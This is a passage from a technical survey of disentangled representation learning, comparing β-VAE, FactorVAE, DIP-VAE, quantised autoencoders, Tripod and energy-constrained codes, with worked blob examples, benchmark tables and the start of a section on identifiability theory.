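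Michlo and colleagues then built a set of images, XYSquares, in which this match is absent. A red, a green and a blue square, each 8 pixels wide, move on an 8-by-8 grid of non-overlapping positions. The two coordinates of each square give six factors and 262,144 images. Moving one square to any other cell, near or far, changes exactly 128 of the 12,288 pixel values. Pixel differences therefore don't indicate the order of the rows and columns. The factors would be obvious to a person, but the VAE-based methods tested failed to disentangle them. Changing the reconstruction loss to reflect the distance between positions let the VAEs capture the factors.

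Michlo and colleagues conclude that the data and the reconstruction loss contribute more to disentanglement than the KL term does. This is consistent with the role of the diagonal posterior, which adds independent noise to each dimension. Pixel distances influence which images get neighbouring codes, but rotating the latent space leaves the distances between codes unchanged. The independent noise makes the loss lower for some rotations than for others.

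A standard VAE can separate factors without added pressure, but only when the directions of variation that take the fewest bits to encode happen to match the factors people have in mind. Nobody knows how often they match in data outside the standard test sets.

Zietlow and colleagues set D equal to K throughout to keep pruning from obscuring the alignment, so the β-VAE's fall from 0.60 to 0.09 on 3D Shapes happened without surplus dimensions. The mechanism also weakens the counting argument, which treats the directions of the latent dimensions as independent. In a VAE, the effects of the active dimensions tend to be perpendicular, so aligning one dimension restricts the directions left for the rest.

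## How far do penalties for statistical independence help?

A standard VAE separates factors only when the images happen to suit its loss, so many researchers have added explicit pressure. The best-known methods penalize statistical dependence between latent dimensions. If the factors are independent, a code that gives each factor its own dimension has independent dimensions too, so dependence suggests that the code hasn't separated the factors. But independent dimensions can still mix factors. For the blob images, the mixed variables p and q from the impossibility theorem are as independent as the positions h and v.

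### Total correlation

Independence is a property of the codes of the whole data set, not of one image's code. Let q(z) be the distribution of codes that results from picking an image at random and sampling from its posterior, and let q(zⱼ) be the distribution of latent dimension j on its own. The total correlation is

TC(z) = KL(q(z) ‖ q(z₁) q(z₂) … q(z_D)).

The total correlation of the latent dimensions is zero if they are independent and positive otherwise. For two jointly Gaussian dimensions with correlation ρ, it equals −½ ln(1 − ρ²).

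Chen and colleagues showed that the KL term of a standard VAE already contains the total correlation. Averaged over all images, the KL term equals

I(x; z) + TC(z) + Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ)).

Here I(x; z) is the information the code carries about the image, and the sum measures how far each dimension's overall distribution is from the prior.

In the earlier blob calculation, encoding h once took about 2.3 nats, and duplicating it in a surplus dimension took another 1.6. If h is Gaussian, the two copies have a correlation of 0.98 and a total correlation of 1.6 nats, which accounts for the whole increase. The standard VAE therefore discourages duplicates by penalising total correlation with a weight of 1.

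### Four modified losses

Write L for the standard VAE objective, averaged over the images. Training maximises each of the following:

- β-VAE: E[log p(x | z)] − β KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))
- β-TCVAE: E[log p(x | z)] − I(x; z) − β TC(z) − Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ))
- FactorVAE: L − γ TC(z)
- DIP-VAE: L − λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ² − λ₂ Σᵢ (Cᵢᵢ − 1)²

The β-VAE increases the weight of the whole KL term by setting β above 1. Chen and colleagues designed the β-TCVAE to increase only the weight of the total correlation. Kim and Mnih independently proposed FactorVAE in *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018), and it has the same objective as the β-TCVAE when γ = β − 1.

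The two methods differ in how they estimate the total correlation, which takes too much computation to calculate exactly at every training step. FactorVAE shuffles the values of each latent dimension separately across a batch of codes, which breaks any dependence between dimensions. It trains a discriminator network to distinguish real codes from shuffled ones and computes the estimate from the discriminator's output. The β-TCVAE uses a biased formula that requires only the current batch and no extra network.

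*Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations* (Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan, 2017) introduced DIP-VAE, which penalises covariance between latent dimensions. Covariance is easier to compute than total correlation but detects only linear dependence. DIP-VAE-I penalises the covariance of the means μ, while DIP-VAE-II penalises the covariance of the sampled codes, including their noise.

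These choices affect surplus dimensions differently. The table gives the penalty, in nats, that each method adds to the standard VAE loss in the blob example.

| Method | Only dimension that encodes h | Second copy of h | Inactive dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 2.3(β − 1) | 1.6(β − 1) | 0 |
| β-TCVAE | 0 | 1.6(β − 1) | 0 |
| FactorVAE | 0 | 1.6γ | 0 |
| DIP-VAE-I | about 0 | 1.9λ₁ | λ₂ |
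| DIP-VAE-II | 0 | 1.9λ₁ | 0 |

For the same β, the β-VAE and the β-TCVAE penalise a duplicate latent dimension equally. But the β-VAE also penalises useful information, so a high β can remove factors along with surplus dimensions. Kim and Mnih show a β-VAE that used three latent dimensions to encode the horizontal position, vertical position and scale of the dSprites shapes but ignored their orientation.

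A total correlation penalty avoids that drawback, but a low total correlation is not enough for disentanglement. Kim and Mnih point out that a code of pure noise has zero total correlation but carries no information about the images. The penalty also discourages some harmless codes. A continuous code needs a ring to represent a periodic factor, and the penalty discourages the ring because the sine and cosine of an angle depend on each other. DIP-VAE allows the ring because the sine and cosine are uncorrelated over a full turn.

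A penalty on total correlation discourages some mixed codes but not others. If h and v are uniform, the diagonals h + v and h − v have a total correlation of 1 − ln 2, or about 0.31 nats, so a heavy penalty strongly favors h and v over them. The mixed variables p and q have a total correlation of zero, so no penalty weight can rule them out.

### A penalty that keeps surplus dimensions active

DIP-VAE-I is unusual because it penalises inactive dimensions. An inactive dimension has the same mean for every image, so the variance of that mean is 0 instead of the target 1. On dSprites, Kumar and colleagues set λ₂ to ten times λ₁, so an inactive dimension adds about five times as much to the loss as an exact copy of h. The model can avoid both penalties by filling the spare dimension with a function of h that is uncorrelated with h, such as the squared distance from the middle of the image.

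Kumar and colleagues warn that keeping every dimension active may split a factor over several dimensions, and recommend DIP-VAE-II when there are fewer factors than latent dimensions. In DIP-VAE-II, the noise in an inactive dimension supplies the required variance of 1.

The dSprites results support the warning only weakly. They use the SAP score, which measures how much better each factor is predicted by its best latent dimension than by its second best.

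| Model | SAP score | Reconstruction error per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Standard VAE | 0.04 | 0.0017 |
| β-VAE, β = 60 | 0.55 | 0.0113 |
| DIP-VAE-I, λ₁ = 10 | 0.19 | 0.0018 |
| DIP-VAE-II, λ₁ = 5 | 0.22 | 0.0023 |
| DIP-VAE-II, λ₁ = 500 | 0.53 | 0.0079 |

At similar weights, the two versions of DIP-VAE scored about the same. DIP-VAE-II did much better only with a weight of 500, which more than tripled its reconstruction error, and an extra penalty on third moments. On photographs of faces, which vary in many more ways, DIP-VAE-I scored nearly as well as the best DIP-VAE-II with a much lower reconstruction error. This fits the idea that DIP-VAE-I suits data that leave the model few spare dimensions, but the two data sets differ in many other ways.

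### Comparing more than 12,000 models

Chen and colleagues reported in 2018 that the β-TCVAE achieved higher MIG scores than the β-VAE while modelling the data better. They also found that models with a lower total correlation tended to be better disentangled, and that dropping the I(x; z) term made no significant difference. They concluded that the β-VAE works because of its total correlation penalty. *Disentangling Granularity* (2025) calls the role of I(x; z) controversial.

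A much larger study by Locatello and colleagues found no such clear advantage for any method. They compared six kinds of model: the β-VAE, FactorVAE, the β-TCVAE, both versions of DIP-VAE, and AnnealedVAE, which gradually raises the target for the KL term. They trained each kind with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds on each of seven data sets, for a total of 12,600 models. The longer 2020 version of the study covers more than 14,000.

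The data sets were dSprites, 3D Shapes, pictures of cars (Cars3D), greyscale photographs of toys (SmallNORB), and three variants of dSprites with random colours, noisy backgrounds or patches of Edvard Munch's *The Scream*. Every model had ten latent dimensions.

Locatello and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in disentanglement scores they could predict from the training choices. On average, the type of penalty explained 37% of the variance within a data set. Type and strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. A run with a poor penalty strength could therefore beat a run with a good one if it had a luckier seed, and no method was consistently the best.

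This would matter less if researchers could recognise the good runs. Locatello and colleagues tested whether four measures that require no labels could identify them: the reconstruction error, the KL term, the overall VAE objective and the estimated total correlation. They found some correlations with the disentanglement scores, but no pattern held across data sets.

They also tested whether good settings carry over from one data set to another. They selected the type and strength of penalty that scored best in one case, trained a model with those settings and a different seed, and compared it with a randomly chosen model. The table shows how often the model with the selected settings did at least as well as the random one.

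| | Same data set | Different data set |
|---|---|---|
| Same disentanglement score | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Randomly chosen score | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Reaching the 80.7% requires already having labels for the data in question. Without labels, settings that worked well on another data set were only slightly better than a random choice, and they gave no way to tell a good seed from a bad one.

Stronger penalties generally made the sampled codes less dependent, as measured by total correlation, but made the means more dependent. The exception was DIP-VAE-I, which penalises the covariance of the means directly. Evaluators usually score the means, which exclude the sampling noise.

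Surplus dimensions could contribute to this difference. Suppose z₁ tracks h with little noise, and the mean of z₃ also tracks h but accounts for only 1% of z₃'s variance. The sampled values of z₁ and z₃ then have a correlation of about 0.1 and a total correlation of only 0.005 nats, so even a heavy penalty hardly affects them. But their means are perfectly correlated, so a MIG score computed from the means treats z₃ as a full duplicate of z₁, even though z₃ is almost inactive.

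### Does the penalty need spare dimensions?

If a heavier KL term works by removing surplus dimensions, it might do harm when there are few to remove. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* that it does. They trained 90 models, using six architectures on five data sets with three seeds each, and every model had ten latent dimensions.

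The architectures were a standard VAE, a β-VAE with β = 4, FactorVAE, a β-TCVAE, DIP-VAE-II and a model with quantised codes. The data sets included CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs, for which ten yes-or-no attributes served as factors. The table compares the standard VAE with the β-VAE. DCI here means the DCI disentanglement score, which measures modularity. This score failed numerically on MPI3D when some dimensions were inactive.

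| Data | Factors | DCI: VAE | DCI: β-VAE | MIG: VAE | MIG: β-VAE | Active dimensions in the β-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 5 | 0.100 | 0.305 | 0.005 | 0.118 | 10 |
| 3D Shapes | 6 | 0.669 | 0.805 | 0.035 | 0.169 | 10 |
| MPI3D | 7 | – | – | 0.085 | 0.049 | 8 |
| CelebA | 10 | 0.099 | 0.087 | 0.004 | 0.007 | 10 |
| SmallNORB | 5 | 0.268 | 0.223 | 0.097 | 0.115 | 7 |

Roy and colleagues conclude that the β-VAE helps when the code has many spare dimensions, as with dSprites and 3D Shapes, and hurts when the number of factors approaches ten. They say the heavier KL term switches off dimensions the model needs for MPI3D and CelebA. They advise using many more latent dimensions than factors.

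SmallNORB doesn't fit this account. It has five factors, as many as dSprites, yet its DCI score fell. Its MIG score rose, so the direction of the change depends on the metric. Roy and colleagues suggest that the model needed more dimensions because SmallNORB has only 24,300 images, but that explanation depends on the amount of data, not on the surplus of latent dimensions.

The change on CelebA is too small to show whether the penalty helped or hurt. In this study, the β-TCVAE had all three weights set to 1, which makes its loss the same as the standard VAE's, so differences between their scores indicate how much scores vary when the penalty doesn't change. On CelebA, their DCI scores differed by 0.018, more than the 0.012 between the standard VAE and the β-VAE. The fall in MIG on MPI3D is probably real, because it is much larger than the MIG difference between the standard VAE and the β-TCVAE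 on that dataset.

The counts of active dimensions don't show a shortage either. The β-VAE kept eight dimensions active for the seven factors of MPI3D and seven for the five factors of SmallNORB. On CelebA, where it supposedly had too few active dimensions, it kept all ten.

These counts are hard to compare between data sets. Roy and colleagues called a dimension active if changing it altered the decoded image by more than 1 unit of squared error, but the average effect of a β-VAE dimension was 18.8 units on 3D Shapes and 2.4 on SmallNORB. On dSprites, the weakest dimension in one model was barely above this threshold, at 1.06, and some dimensions had almost no KL.

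The results on 3D Shapes are clearer. Even the weakest β-VAE dimension had an effect of 9.7, so the penalty improved modularity without switching off any dimensions. One would expect a high DCI score with a MIG of only 0.169 from a code that keeps factors mostly apart but spreads some of them over several dimensions. Some spreading may be unavoidable because the three hues are periodic.

Roy and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only ten latent dimensions, so their study can't isolate the effect of surplus dimensions. They expect that 20 or 50 would have given the β-VAE enough capacity, but Dai and colleagues' analysis of linear VAEs suggests otherwise. Once a linear VAE has enough latent dimensions, adding more doesn't bring back a factor that it leaves out because β is too high. If the same is true of Roy's networks, lowering β would help on MPI3D, but adding dimensions would not.

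The study also gives little evidence that a total correlation penalty is safer when dimensions are scarce. Roy and colleagues describe FactorVAE as slightly better than the standard VAE on MPI3D, but its average MIG was lower, at 0.079 against 0.085. On dSprites, FactorVAE's DCI score stayed between 0.130 and 0.138 as γ rose from 10 to 80. Roy and colleagues suspect that the discriminator had stopped providing a useful signal at their batch size of 512. Kim and Mnih had used batches of 64, so the problem may be the training setup rather than the penalty.

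Raising β had a much larger effect. In a single run at each setting on dSprites, the DCI score was 0.094 with β = 1, 0.471 with β = 4, 0.384 with β = 8 and 0.573 with β = 16. But three runs with β = 4 ranged from 0.157 to 0.471, so the dip at β = 8 could easily be chance. A heavier KL term evidently helps on dSprites, but even the best score is far from full disentanglement.

### Rotation in three dimensions

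A large surplus of latent dimensions didn't help the β-VAE in an earlier experiment by Pfau, Higgins and colleagues (*Disentangling by Subspace Diffusion*, 2020). They rendered 100,000 images each of a toy-like rabbit and a dragon, turned to every orientation and lit from every direction. A disentangled code would represent the object's rotation separately from the direction of the light.

Rotation can vary in three independent ways and the direction of the light in two. Both wrap around, so a continuous code needs at least five dimensions for rotation and three for the light. The models had 32 latent dimensions, leaving up to 24 to spare. Pfau and colleagues trained 130 β-VAEs on each object, with β between 1 and 30 and ten seeds per setting.

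With β = 1, the models kept too many informative dimensions to represent the two factors separately. With β = 30, the code for the rabbit collapsed, leaving no informative dimensions. To find the best models in between, Pfau and colleagues used a score that compares the codes learned from different seeds and requires no labels. The highest-scoring models had two or four informative dimensions, too few to represent both factors completely, but each of these dimensions still responded to both rotation and light.

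Pfau and colleagues tested whether the β-VAE codes kept the information separate but not aligned with individual dimensions. They used GEOMANCER, their algorithm for finding separate groups of directions in a set of points, and measured the average angle between the directions it found and the true ones. A random guess gives an error of about 1.26 radians. Given the true rotation and light direction for each image, the algorithm had an error of 0.02 radians. Given the β-VAE codes, its error was close to chance, at 1.30 for the rabbit and 1.15 for the dragon.

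GEOMANCER works only if distances between codes reflect distances between the true factor values, so its failure doesn't prove that the codes contained no separation at all. But together with the inspection of individual dimensions, the failure shows that neither a large surplus of latent dimensions nor a wide range of β values was enough to disentangle the factors.

### When the factors are correlated

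The case for independence penalties depends on the factors being independent, which they often aren't in real data. For example, taller people tend to have longer feet, although height and foot length can vary separately.

Suppose the blob's horizontal and vertical positions, h and v, are Gaussian with equal variance and a correlation of 0.9. A code that separates them has a total correlation of 0.83 nats, while a code that mixes them into h + v and h − v, which are independent, has a total correlation of zero. A FactorVAE with γ = 10 would add 8.3 nats to the loss of the separated code and nothing to that of the mixed code. The penalty therefore favours mixing, and does so more strongly as γ increases.

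*On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager et al., 2021) proves a more general result for a prior that treats the latent dimensions as independent. If the factors are dependent, a model must have an entangled code to match the data distribution exactly. A disentangled model would generate combinations of factors that are rare or absent in the data, such as very tall people with tiny feet. The proof assumes a smooth, invertible map between factors and codes, which requires D = K, so surplus dimensions don't cause this entanglement.

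They then trained 4,260 models, 2,880 of them without any supervision. The unsupervised models used the same six methods as the study by Locatello and colleagues, on versions of dSprites, 3D Shapes and MPI3D in which one pair of factors was correlated. At the strongest correlation, the values of the two factors stayed close to a straight line, with a spread of a fifth of their range.

Träuble and colleagues measured how hard it was to separate each pair of factors in the code, with higher scores meaning more entanglement. The table compares the correlated pair with the median of the other pairs.

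| Data and correlated pair | No correlation | Strongest correlation | Other pairs, strongest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes: object size and orientation | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| dSprites: orientation and horizontal position | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D: the two arm joints | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

The effect was large on 3D Shapes and much smaller on the other two. In the inspected 3D Shapes models, one latent dimension usually followed the line along which size and orientation changed together, and another followed deviations from that line, as expected from the blob example. Weak correlations had little effect. At the weakest setting, the score for the correlated pair on 3D Shapes was 0.13.

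In an earlier, smaller experiment on images of faces, Chen and colleagues reported that the β-TCVAE could help separate correlated factors. But they relied on MIG, which averages over all factors, and Träuble and colleagues found that such overall scores can hide the entanglement of a single pair of factors.

The mixed codes still contained enough information to recover the two factors. Träuble and colleagues used 100 labelled images to fit a linear correction to the two mixed dimensions of each trained model. This reduced the average entanglement score on 3D Shapes from 0.38 to 0.17. Training on pairs of images that differed in only one factor worked better and often produced a perfect DCI score, even with the strongest correlation.

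## Do constraints on the form of the code work better?

Some researchers have restricted the values each latent dimension can take, instead of penalising dependence between dimensions. In 2023, Hsu and colleagues introduced latent quantisation, which allows each dimension only a few values.

### A few allowed values per dimension

The quantised autoencoder works in four steps:

1. The encoder computes an ordinary real number for each latent dimension.
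2. Each dimension has its own list of ten allowed values, and the model rounds the encoder's number to the nearest one.
3. The decoder computes the image from the rounded numbers.
4. Training adjusts both networks and the allowed values. Rounding has no useful gradient, so the training algorithm passes gradients through this step unchanged. Two small loss terms keep the encoder's numbers close to the allowed values.

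Training also uses unusually strong weight decay, which shrinks the weights of both networks towards zero and so favours simple functions. Hsu and colleagues conjecture that the simplest way to generate the images from such an organised code is the true one, or close to it.

The blob images show why both parts matter. Suppose h and v are whole numbers from 0 to 9, and the code has two dimensions with ten allowed values each. The code (h, v) fits exactly, but the diagonals don't, because h + v and h − v each take 19 different values. The last digits of h + v and h + 2v also fit and together identify every position, even though each depends on both factors. Under this code, a small change in one latent dimension can move the blob from one edge of the image to the other. A decoder needs a complicated function to produce such jumps, and weight decay discourages complicated functions.

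A surplus dimension weakens the restriction. With three dimensions, the model can store half of h + v and half of h − v + 9, both rounded down, and use the third dimension to record whether h + v is odd or even. Each dimension takes at most ten values, so the diagonals still fit. As D grows, quantisation rules out fewer mixed codes, and disentanglement depends more on weight decay.

### Plain, penalised and quantised models

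Hsu and colleagues ran the clearest comparison of models with and without explicit pressure when there are surplus dimensions. They used four datasets: 3D Shapes, with six factors; photographs from MPI3D, with seven; Falcor3D, a single scene rendered under varying lights and camera positions, with seven; and Isaac3D, a rendered robot arm holding objects, with nine. Every model had twice as many latent dimensions as factors and the same kind of encoder and decoder. The table gives averages over the four datasets. InfoM measures modularity, InfoC measures compactness, and InfoE measures how well a linear model predicts the factors.

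| Model | InfoM | InfoC | InfoE | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| Quantised autoencoder | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.59 |

On 3D Shapes, the plain autoencoder had an InfoM of 0.41, meaning that on average only about half of the information in a latent dimension concerned its main factor. The quantised autoencoder scored 0.95, which corresponds to about 96%. The plain autoencoder's InfoE was still 0.98, so its code contained the factors but mixed them within dimensions.

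These results suggest that a plain autoencoder with surplus dimensions rarely separates the factors by itself. They don't show that the surplus caused the mixing, because Hsu and colleagues didn't train the same models with D = K. The β-VAE's advantage over the plain autoencoder is also hard to attribute to a heavier KL term. Hsu and colleagues chose β for each data set from values between 0.1 and 10, so some selected models may have weighted the KL term no more heavily than a standard VAE does.

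Quantisation improved modularity more than compactness. Six dimensions with ten values each are enough to give each of the 480,000 images in 3D Shapes its own code, but the model had twelve dimensions, and nothing in its loss forced it to leave the other six unused. On Falcor3D, the β-VAE matched the quantised model's modularity score (InfoM) of 0.71 and had a much higher compactness score (InfoC), 0.70 against 0.44.

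Both quantisation and weight decay contributed to the result. Without weight decay, the quantised model's average InfoM fell from 0.76 to 0.63 and its DCI disentanglement from 0.59 to 0.49. When all dimensions shared one list of allowed values, the scores were 0.68 and 0.52. Weight decay alone evidently wasn't enough, since Hsu and colleagues also tuned it for the plain autoencoder, though over a lower range. They say they don't understand why their method works as well as it does.

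They also worry that a discrete code may suit these benchmarks too well, because their factors are discrete. Only three of the 29 factors in the four data sets have more than ten values. Two of those are the arm joints in MPI3D, with 40 values each, and the quantised model scored lowest on MPI3D, with an InfoM of 0.61 and a DCI disentanglement of 0.36. But MPI3D also consists of photographs, which may be harder to disentangle for other reasons, so a fair test would need data with continuous factors.

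### Tripod

Hsu, Hamid and colleagues (2024), in *Tripod*, combined three biases in one autoencoder:

- **Quantisation:** Each latent dimension takes one of 12 fixed, evenly spaced values.
- **Independence:** A penalty discourages total correlation between latent dimensions. The encoder adds no noise, so the method smooths the codes in each batch before estimating their distribution.
- **Separate effects:** A penalty on the decoder discourages one latent dimension from changing the effect of another.

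The third penalty uses the decoder's second derivatives. Let Hᵢⱼ be the second derivative of a decoder unit's output with respect to zᵢ and zⱼ, and let σᵢ be the standard deviation of zᵢ over the data. The penalty is

Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Hᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ)² / Σᵢ,ⱼ (Hᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ)².

The penalty is zero when the effect of each dimension does not depend on the others. An earlier version used only the sum of Hᵢⱼ² for i ≠ j, which a model can reduce by spreading its latent values over a wider range, without removing any interaction. That version also discouraged models from switching off surplus dimensions, because shrinking a dimension's range makes the decoder more sharply curved along it. Such rescaling does not affect the new version. A simpler combination of the three biases, which used the earlier penalty, had an average InfoC of 0.44, compared with 0.59 for Tripod. Hsu and colleagues attribute this difference to Tripod's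 ability to switch off dimensions.

They tested Tripod on the same four data sets and retrained the quantised autoencoder with newer networks.

| Model | InfoM | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|
| Quantised autoencoder | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Tripod | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Tripod without the independence penalty | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Tripod without the penalty on interactions | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Tripod with 144 values per dimension | 0.56 | 0.51 |

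Making the quantisation finer did the most harm. With 144 values per dimension, the code is nearly continuous, and Tripod scored below the quantised autoencoder despite its two extra penalties. This strengthens the worry about discrete benchmarks. The scores also somewhat overstate what to expect on unlabelled data, because Hsu and colleagues reported the saved model with the best InfoM from each training run, and computing InfoM requires the true factors.

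### Non-negative codes that use little energy

A different restriction comes from neuroscience. A neuron can't fire at a negative rate, and firing uses energy. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, required every latent value to be zero or more and penalised both the squared latent values and the squared network weights.

Suppose factors a and b are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1. A code that separates them must add 1 to each to avoid negative values, giving (a + 1, b + 1). A code that mixes them can use the diagonals u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2. Both can be as low as −√2, so this code must add √2 to each, giving (u + √2, v + √2).

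The energy is the average of the squared latent values, which equals their total variance plus the squares of the added constants. The total variance is 2/3 for both codes. The constants add 1 + 1 = 2 to the energy of the separated code and 2 + 2 = 4 to that of the mixed one, for totals of 2.67 and 4.67. The mixed code has higher energy because a and b sometimes reach their extremes together.

Whittington and colleagues proved that this holds generally for independent factors with the same variance and the same symmetric range. Their theorem covers linear codes and data in which the factors have perpendicular effects of equal size. Among the non-negative codes that allow perfect reconstruction with a fixed total of squared decoder weights, every lowest-energy code is modular. A linear VAE favors neither the factors nor their diagonals on the same data.

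The theorem allows any number of surplus dimensions but doesn't guarantee compactness. Four copies of a latent dimension, each at half strength, have the same total energy as the original, and giving each copy half the original decoder weight leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged.

### When factors reach their extremes together

*Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu et al., 2024) found that whether the factors disentangle depends on which combinations of their extreme values occur in the data, so the factors don't need to be independent.

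In the example, suppose the data contain only points where |a| + |b| is at most c. When c = 2, every combination in the square occurs, and lower values of c cut off its corners. As long as c is at least 1, a and b can each still reach −1, so the separated code needs the same constants as before. But the diagonals can go no lower than −c/√2, so the squares of their constants add up to c².

| Largest allowed value of \|a\| + \|b\| | Share of the square removed | Squared constants, separated code | Squared constants, mixed code |
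|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 2 | 4 |
| 1.41 | 17% | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 50% | 2 | 1 |

Once the cuts remove more than 17% of the square, the mixed code uses less energy.

Dorrell and colleagues proved an exact condition for any number of factors, provided that D is larger than K. First shift each factor to have mean 0, and reverse its sign if necessary so that its minimum is no further from 0 than its maximum. The best linear code is modular if and only if, for every possible mixture with at least two nonzero weights wⱼ,

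(min Σⱼ wⱼsⱼ)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ wᵢwⱼ E[sᵢsⱼ] > Σⱼ (wⱼ min sⱼ)².

The minima are over the data points. In the example, the condition means that the data must extend beyond a circle of radius 1 in every diagonal direction. The full square does, and its corners can be cut only as far as the circle before the condition fails.

If all four corners occur, the condition holds however strongly a and b are correlated. A penalty on total correlation, by contrast, can favour the diagonals when the correlation is strong. Because the theory assumes perfect reconstruction, even one very rare data point can change which code is best. Dorrell and colleagues created a data set in which removing a single point changed the best code from modular to mixed. They also found that models that are allowed some reconstruction error ignore points with very low probability.

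The same pattern appeared in nonlinear networks, including the quantised autoencoder on Isaac3D images. Removing the corners of the factors' joint range reduced modularity more than removing data from the middle or adding correlations that left the corners in place.

*Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) extends the exact condition to linear data in which the factors' effects on the image overlap. The penalty on weights then encourages the model to encode overlapping factors in similar directions. This can change the best code from one that separates the factors to one that mixes them, or the reverse.

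### How surplus dimensions can undo the preference

The published version of the 2022 theorem didn't require the code to be linear, and without that condition it is false. Whittington and colleagues later corrected it and gave a counterexample with two factors and four latent dimensions. Their code stores the positive and negative parts of each diagonal separately:

(max(u, 0), max(v, 0), max(−u, 0), max(−v, 0)).

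The decoder recovers u by subtracting the third number from the first, and v by subtracting the fourth from the second. None of the values is negative, so the code needs no added constants. It uses half the energy of the best linear code with the same sum of squared decoder weights, even though every dimension depends on both factors.

Splitting a and b themselves into positive and negative parts would use the same energy, so the constraints no longer favour the factors over the diagonals. Splitting both directions takes four dimensions, which is possible only with a surplus. When D = K, a linear decoder that reconstructs the data perfectly forces the code to be linear, and the theorem holds without the extra condition. Surplus dimensions therefore remove a bias towards separation in this case, but this shows only that a mixed code can be among the best, not that training will find it.

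*Convex Efficient Coding* suggests that whether a variable is split into positive and negative parts depends on the data. In the model it analyses, splitting saves energy when the variable is often far from its resting value, but not when it is usually near that value.

Non-negativity and low energy have helped less than quantisation. Whittington and colleagues reported that a VAE with these constraints generally had a higher MIG on 3D Shapes than a β-VAE. But in the 2023 comparison by Hsu and colleagues, an autoencoder with these constraints had an average InfoM of 0.54 and a DCI disentanglement of 0.29. Both scores were higher than the plain autoencoder's and lower than the β-VAE's.

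### The best scores in 2025 and 2026

In *Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations*, Velasquez Olivera, Thomas and Saad (2026) replaced each latent number with a vector from a learned list. Their model combines each vector with a fixed random label, adds the results, and uses the labels to approximately recover each vector from the sum. On the four data sets that Hsu and colleagues used, with 1.5 times as many latent vectors as factors, the model had an average InfoM of 0.68 and a DCI disentanglement of 0.67. The quantised autoencoder scored 0.65 and 0.59 in the same study.

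Three studies have reported average InfoM scores of 0.76, 0.68 and 0.65 for the quantised autoencoder on these data sets. The spread is as large as Tripod's advantage over this autoencoder, so comparisons between studies can't reliably rank the best methods. Velasquez Olivera and colleagues didn't test Tripod.

The highest recent scores on 3D Shapes come from models that generate images by gradually transforming random noise. In *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching*, Chi, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict the direction in which noise should move to become a given image. An encoder summarises the image in several short vectors, called tokens, which guide the network. The model divides each predicted movement among the tokens, and a penalty discourages tokens from contributing to the same part of the movement.

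Chi and colleagues also varied the number of tokens, so their study is a rare direct test of surplus capacity. The table gives DCI disentanglement scores.

| Tokens | 3D Shapes (K = 6) | Simulated MPI3D (K = 7) | Cars3D (K = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| 15 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| 30 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

Going from 10 tokens to 30 barely changed modularity on 3D Shapes and raised it on the other two datasets. This is evidence against the strong form of the claim, at least for models with explicit pressure. However, DCI disentanglement can rise with the size of a code even when the code is no more modular. The extra tokens made the code less compact on 3D Shapes and MPI3D. On MPI3D, DCI completeness fell from 0.61 to 0.57.

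The structure of the model mattered more than the penalty. With 20 tokens, removing the penalty lowered the score on 3D Shapes from 0.98 to 0.95, while replacing the mechanism that lets each part of the image draw on individual tokens lowered it to 0.68. On MPI3D, the same changes lowered the score from 0.71 to 0.64 and 0.44, respectively.

*Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (2025) also notes that overestimating the number of factors makes a code less compact but doesn't necessarily entangle it. Its method, Cliff, scored 0.80 on DCI disentanglement on the 3D Shapes dataset.

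*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) and *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) both report recovering all six factors of 3D Shapes. On a simulated version of MPI3D, however, the second paper's method was only competitive with EncDiff, an earlier model that scored 0.69 on DCI disentanglement in the comparison by Chi and colleagues.

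Modularity is close to perfect on 3D Shapes but much lower on harder images. On the MPI3D photographs, Tripod had a DCI disentanglement of 0.54, and the model by Velasquez Olivera and colleagues had 0.55.

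## What assumptions or extra information guarantee recovery of the factors?

Identifiability theorems give conditions under which every model that fits the data perfectly must recover the factors. They address the question of which data a constraint will suit, which the experiments with constrained models can't show in advance.

A model is identifiable if different settings of its parameters produce different distributions of data. Hyvärinen and colleagues use a simulated coin as an example of a model that isn't identifiable. A program draws a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prints "heads" if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on μ/σ, so no number of tosses can distinguish μ = 1, σ = 1 from μ = 2, σ = 2. Better training can't help, because the ambiguity is in the model. For data factors, the usual goal is to recover them up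 to order and a separate, possibly nonlinear, rescaling of each.

### Linear mixtures

Linear independent component analysis (ICA) is the classic case in which recovery is possible. It assumes that the data are x = As, where A is an invertible square matrix and s contains K independent factors, each with variance 1. Removing the correlations from the data and rescaling them to equal variance leaves only an unknown rotation (or reflection). With two factors a and b, every remaining candidate code has the form

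y₁ = a cos θ + b sin θ, y₂ = −a sin θ + b cos θ.

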